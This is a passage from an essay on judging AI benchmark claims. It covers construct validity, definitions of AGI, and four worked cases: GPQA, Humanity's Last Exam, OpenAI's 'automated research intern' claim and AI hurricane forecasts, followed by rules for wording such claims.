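The second step is close to Regnault's test, and the third can catch problems that the second misses. Suppose every reasoning test in use actually measures skill at multiple-choice questions. The tests could agree perfectly and pass the second step. But if the emotional-intelligence test is also multiple choice, its scores would follow the reasoning scores, contrary to the network's prediction. The evaluator would then have a reason to suspect the format.

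According to the paper, evaluators should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because people know so little about how to build them well. This is sensible for now. Revising the network has more serious consequences, since it changes what "reasoning" means. An evaluator who does revise it should test the new version on models whose scores were not used in the revision. Otherwise, it will match the scores only because the evaluator revised it to match them.

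Passing every check shows only that a network's scores are consistent with the theory. The paper accepts this, but argues that consistency still gives people some justification for using words such as "reasoning" for language models. If reasoning causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so finding them is necessary but not sufficient to show that it does.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI lacks such a network. Without one, an evaluator might see a system reason well about physics and assume that it reasons equally well about psychology. Even in psychology, *ALIGNS* (2025) still describes building these networks as a challenge 70 years after Cronbach and Meehl proposed them. The ALIGNS system used a language model to map how questionnaires relate to one another. The map showed that two widely used instruments for anxiety and depression reflect a single dimension of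 emotional distress, despite their different names. Tests with the same name can also measure different things.

A network for AI might also need frequent revision, because the relations between abilities may change with each generation of models. Krakauer found that a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among newer models trained to reason at length. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence.

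### Defining general intelligence by a set of tests

Some researchers define the ability by a set of tests they choose instead of waiting for a network, much as Bridgman defined length by a procedure for measuring it. They have done this most prominently for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten parts, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The parts include mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and each is worth 10%. A total of 100% "signifies AGI". GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term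 memories.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to weighting the ten parts equally. A system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for long-term memory would still earn nine points towards AGI from those two parts, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar case, a system that scores 90% overall but has a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. The objection is a good reason not to read 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", but it does not undermine the definition, because a system with no long-term memory cannot score 100%.

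A system could score 100% and still lack general intelligence, because the ten abilities are only a sample. People's broad abilities tend to go together, so psychologists can infer a lot about the rest from a sample. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which suggests that these links are weaker in AI systems. A developer might fix each of the ten weaknesses separately and produce a system that is no better at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. A reader who takes "AGI" to mean a system that can do any job would be expecting more than their definition covers.

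A system might also pass a benchmark by using a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs or a search tool, and they warn that this can create an illusion of generality. But a harness that kept excellent notes might pass every memory test on their list. They would then have to either count the notes as memory or add a requirement about the system's internal workings, which the tests cannot check.

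A score of 100% is not sufficient for general intelligence, and the definition is also wrong to make it necessary. A blind person could not get full marks for visual processing, yet nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on tasks it was not prepared for. He argued in 2019 that with enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any particular task, so high scores alone are weak evidence of intelligence. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find easy and that a system should not be able to solve from memory.

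A system could pass these puzzles too without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. It might be good at one family of abstract puzzles but slow to learn anything else, or its developer might have trained it on millions of similar puzzles, which would give it skill without efficiency. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports the defenders' reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That is fair, since a system that can't solve a puzzle almost everyone can solve clearly lacks something people have, but a system that passes may still lack a great deal.

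After systems began to beat the first ARC test by using more computing power, the organisers published a harder version. Critics could call this moving the goalposts, while Chang might call it iteration, since results on the first test helped to reveal its weakness. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the two by asking whether the organisers announce each change openly and apply it only to future results. The ARC organisers did both, although scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

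That is part of a broader framework for judging definitions of AGI. Aguilera Briones grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of the test;
- whether it requires breadth, across areas fixed in advance or through success on unfamiliar tasks;
- whether it states if the system must act autonomously;
- whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match;
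- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies success and who can change it. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Chollet both get high grades on three criteria and partial grades on autonomy and stability.

The framework can't establish whether a definition captures intelligence. The earlier example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would fail on breadth, but a definition based on the decathlon, with ten events fixed in advance, a stated human standard and a sentence about autonomy, could arguably get high grades on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones does not claim that the framework can do this, since the grades are about whether a definition can settle public disputes. They are also one person's judgements, which nobody else has tested yet.

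### The case for a fixed public definition

Defenders of these definitions can accept most of these objections and still want a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that people keep changing the criteria for AGI as AI masters each new task, which makes it impossible to say how far away AGI is. With a fixed list, anyone can test a system and see which abilities are missing. They also specify tasks rather than a particular dataset, so that a developer can't pass by training on known questions and evaluators can switch to better tests. But this means two people may give the same system different scores.

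Aguilera Briones also argues that people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI systems are already AGI, because they define AGI differently. The systems of 2025 would qualify if AGI means outperforming a well-educated adult on a chosen set of many tasks, but not if it means matching that adult on all ten of the abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. This disagreement matters when a law or contract depends on whether AGI has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That figure is easy to check, but as they point out, products such as the iPhone earn billions without being intelligent.

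The history of measurement supports adopting a fixed standard and replacing it when a better one is available. A metal bar, for example, defined the metre until 1960. But the bar set only the size of a unit, so replacing it did not change what people meant by length. A set of tests for AGI defines what counts as general intelligence, so changing the tests can change which systems qualify. A law or contract that uses the term "AGI" should therefore name the definition and version it relies on, and say what happens if the definition changes.

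## Deciding and wording the claim in four published cases

A writer who has a score and a draft sentence about it can save work by first comparing the claim with the measurement. This takes a few minutes and often leads the writer to narrow the claim, which can make the harder checks unnecessary.

1. Write the claim next to the measurement and compare the system and harness, tasks, conditions, scoring, comparison group and date.
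2. Check the score itself: how many questions and runs it rests on, whether the model may have seen the answers, and whether the answer key is sound.
3. Find out whether the same model, data or people shaped both the result and the standard for judging it.
4. If the claim and the measurement match on every point, report the score and stop.
5. If they differ, look for evidence to cover each difference, and estimate how likely the score would be if the broader claim were false.
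6. If the claim is about an ability that nobody can check directly, define the ability and look for agreement between different kinds of test.
7. If evidence is missing, narrow the claim until it fits, or attribute it to whoever made it.

The Stanford HAI policy brief has a shorter version with three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? These are enough to catch most inflated claims, but not a claim that matches the test perfectly and rests on a bad score.

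Neither version specifies how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues think this should depend on the harm a false claim could do. A claim that a system reasons well enough for medical triage needs strict conditions and independent replication, while the same claim about puzzle games needs less. They also want people to look at the evidence only after deciding how much risk to accept. That seems wise, because someone who has already seen an impressive score will be tempted to choose a threshold just below it.

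### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only about 65% of them right. Developers have used high scores to claim much broader abilities. A Stanford HAI brief quotes Anthropic's phrase "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the brief, describes a developer reporting 87% on GPQA as a measure of its model's skill at graduate-level reasoning.

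Reuel points out that GPQA's makers built it to study scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer themselves. As with the IMO, anyone who uses the test for another purpose has to show that it works for that purpose.

Salaudeen and colleagues analyse three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score, and the Stanford brief gives a verdict on each.

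| Claim | What it adds to the measurement | Stanford HAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Other questions of the same kind | Supported for the most part |
| AI can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields | Other sciences and other answer formats | Needs more evidence |
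| AI has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond human specialisms | A construct, and tasks outside science | Largely unsupported |

The claim about multiple-choice questions is nearly identical to the measurement. With 448 questions, the margin of error on a score of 87% is about 3 percentage points. Readers need not rely only on the developer, because experts wrote the questions and Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a subset of them, and compares its scores with those developers report.

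The paper says that whether GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level tests "remains unverified", because nobody has compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The brief says GPQA demonstrates that they do. The paper is more convincing, because the questions in one benchmark cannot show how a model does on a different one.

The claim about specialised scientific fields leaves out the words "multiple-choice" and the names of the three sciences. Each GPQA question has four options, so a system that knows 83% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 87%, or higher if it can rule out some of the wrong options. An evaluator could test how much the options help by asking the same questions without them. To cover other sciences, the brief suggests adding fields such as medicine and engineering.

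General reasoning is much further from what GPQA measures. A system that knew a lot of science but reasoned poorly about anything else might score almost as high as a good general reasoner, so the likelihood ratio is low. GPQA's makers tried to separate reasoning from knowledge by giving non-experts access to Google. The non-experts still did worse than the experts, which suggests that looking up facts is not enough. But Salaudeen and colleagues note that the time limit may have held the non-experts back, and experts also know more facts. The evidence requested in the brief is results on tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles, and comparisons with other reasoning tests.

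The evidence in Reuel's example supports this sentence: "The model answered 87% of GPQA's multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry correctly, according to its developer." Good results on other tests in the same three subjects would justify saying that it "answers such questions accurately", but not claiming "graduate-level reasoning", because those tests would cover the same sciences in the same format.

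### Humanity's Last Exam and "multidisciplinary reasoning"

The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the model 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, under the label "Multidisciplinary reasoning". The exam has 2,500 questions from many academic subjects, with answers a marker can check against a key. The table labels the share of correct answers with the name of a construct.

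*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced the test of the same name, states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, as well as advanced scientific knowledge. It adds that high accuracy would not by itself suggest that a system could do research autonomously or that it was AGI. The best model tested scored 8%, so the paper set these limits before there was any high score to promote or play down.

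Anthropic's label, "multidisciplinary reasoning", has some basis, since Phan and colleagues describe the exam as a measure of technical knowledge and reasoning. But they meant reasoning about structured academic problems, and a reader who sees only the label could easily think of something broader, such as planning a study that combines biology and economics.

The words "with tools" matter a great deal. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, records 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web and run code. That 7.9-point difference is larger than Fable 5.2's 6.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5. A score with tools is a reasonable guide for people who will use the model with the same tools, but a poor measure of what the model knows, because the model may have looked up some of the answers.

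According to the notes, Anthropic also dealt with leaked answers by blocking known websites that discuss the exam and having another Claude model check the transcripts for answers from such sites. It counted confirmed cases as wrong. The same Claude model marked the answers, which is a possible common source of error. This is less worrying than a model marking proofs, because comparing a short answer with a key leaves less room for judgement. If Anthropic marked Fable 5.2 in the same way, a human check of a few hundred answers would show whether the marker was too generous.

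It is also unclear which model answered each question. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that send many biology and cybersecurity questions to older Opus models, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its table with safeguards on. An Opus model may therefore have answered some of the exam's biology questions. If so, 74.2% fairly describes the product customers use but may understate what Fable 5.2 can do alone.

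If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, the margin of sampling error is about 1.7 points, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead over Opus 5.5. The rise from 8% in early 2025 is harder to interpret, because selecting questions that models had failed lowered the early scores, and the newer score is with tools. Models have clearly improved a great deal at these questions, but the difference between 8% and 74.2% is not a good measure of how much.

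A claim that Fable 5.2 can do professional work should rest on evidence about such work. In the same table, it scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on freelance projects. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores has no clear meaning, but the lower score measures performance on the kind of task in the claim.

For the exam, a careful writer could say: "Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, using tools and with its safeguards on, according to Anthropic." The writer could also fairly call this score strong evidence of expert-level performance on closed academic questions, as Phan and colleagues proposed. But "expert-level" is vaguer here than for GPQA, because nobody is an expert in all of the exam's subjects.

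### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in a livestream in October 2025, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described it as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as an AI system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

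Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. This would matter little if OpenAI had published a precise definition in advance, since organisations often define their own goals. But the definition in the September post has no pass mark. "Can carry out" might mean nine tasks in ten or one in fifty, and "human direction" might mean one set of instructions or a correction every hour, so it is hard to say what result would have forced OpenAI to announce that it had missed the goal.

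The definition may also have become easier to meet. In March 2026, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described the promised system as one that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small discoveries. This is a small website's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence. But "autonomously" is a much higher standard than "under human direction", and readers can't check which one OpenAI meant without a definition published before the results.

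OpenAI's September post gave a lot of evidence that its researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. These figures suggest that researchers find agents useful, but they would probably be high even if agents could only do tasks of an hour or two. The success rates are more relevant to whether agents can do longer tasks. They rose between January and July, although more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

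OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agents took.

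| OpenAI's definition of an intern | The November figures |
|---|---|
| Well-defined research tasks | Tasks that researchers chose to give to agents |
| Under human direction | Without human intervention |
| Including tasks of a few days | Tasks of up to eight hours |
| "Can carry out" | 46% and 35%, with no pass mark |

The November figures neither confirm nor refute the September claim. Their standard is harder to meet than the definition because it excludes tasks in which a person stepped in, but easier because it stops at eight hours.

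A rough calculation shows how much the human direction could matter. Suppose a three-day project consists of six half-day tasks, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one unaided. If the outcomes are independent, it completes all six only about 1% of the time (0.46⁶). The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that copes with the first half of a project is more likely to cope with the second. But a person who steps in after each failure could get the same agent through most such projects, and those projects would count under OpenAI's definition.

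The 46% figure also has weaknesses. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks include 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain cases, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for November. Having people outside the company judge a sample of tasks would be a good check on either version.

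OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March is not a pure measure of improvement. It estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 10% of the total to 40%, overall success would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may equally have given agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more, in which case the agents have improved by more than the measured rise.

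Outside evidence can show whether agents are improving, though not whether OpenAI met its goal. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards used for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the points on a marking scheme, which does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI failed every task. METR's evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found fast progress, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

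OpenAI's claim is quite likely true as OpenAI defined it, but the published evidence covers shorter tasks. A reporter could write: "OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, by its own definition and measurements." The November result needs a separate sentence: "OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours."

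### Hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast predicts where a storm will be at set times, such as three or five days ahead. After the storm has passed, analysts work out its real position at those times from satellites, aircraft and radar, and anyone can measure how far off the forecast was. A forecast may persuade people to leave a town, but it can't move the storm, so the model can't influence the position it is scored against.

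AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as accurate as two-day forecasts from earlier models. This could give officials an extra day to prepare. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools.

Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths were smaller, by up to 30% at five days. It was about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength, so Lowry's title fits only the results for paths.

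This measurement passes the checks that the other cases had trouble with. Nobody could have trained the model on the answers, because the storms had not happened yet. The result could have counted against the model, since a storm that turned north when the model predicted west would have increased its error. The claim and the measurement are also both about how close the predictions come to real storms.

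The center's forecasters can see the model's prediction before they issue the forecasts it is compared with. This probably makes the comparison harder for the model. If they move their forecasts towards the model's prediction when they trust it, the two errors become more alike and the model's lead shrinks.

The 2026 figures cover only a limited number of storms and stop in early September, around the usual peak of the Atlantic season. A ten-day storm gives about 20 checkable five-day forecasts, one every six hours, but they are not independent. If the model gets one unusual turn right, it will score well on many of them. "Up to 30%" is the largest improvement, so the average over all forecast times must be smaller.

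An average can also hide a large error on the one storm that hits a large city. Accurate forecasts of a storm's path and strength don't show how well the model would predict flooding, or whether better forecasts led to better evacuations. Claims about flooding and evacuations need their own evidence, such as rainfall records and studies of what officials did.

The evidence supports the claim that "in the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted hurricane paths more accurately than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days." A writer can also say in the present tense that the model "predicts hurricane paths well", because it has done so for storms that nobody had seen when it made the forecasts. A claim that it will beat the official forecasts every year would need evidence from more seasons.

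### Rules for wording the claim

The wording of these four claims often went wrong in small ways that are easy to fix.

- **Name the test.** "Scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam" lets a reader look up the questions. "Scored 74.2% on multidisciplinary reasoning" does not, and suggests that the exam covers all such reasoning.
- **Use the past tense for a result.** The present tense needs results on new tasks, which the hurricane model has.
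- **Give any condition that could have changed the score.** For the exam, this means the tools. For OpenAI's agents, it means the length of the tasks and the absence of human help. The online summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, refers to 46% of "multi-hour research jobs". But tasks of four to eight hours are multi-hour jobs too, and OpenAI's estimate for those was 35%.
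- **Say who marked the result and who set the standard.** "According to Anthropic" takes three words. If a model did the marking, or the company wrote its own definition of success, the reader needs to know that too.
- **Keep words such as "estimated" and "up to".** Removing them makes a sentence shorter but changes an estimate into a count, or the best result into a typical one.
- **Use an ability word only with evidence from outside the test.** "Reasoning", "understanding" and "intern" all suggest that a system can do things nobody tested. A writer who has the outside evidence should still define the word. As Bean and colleagues point out, a definition at least lets people see whether it covers the use they have in mind.
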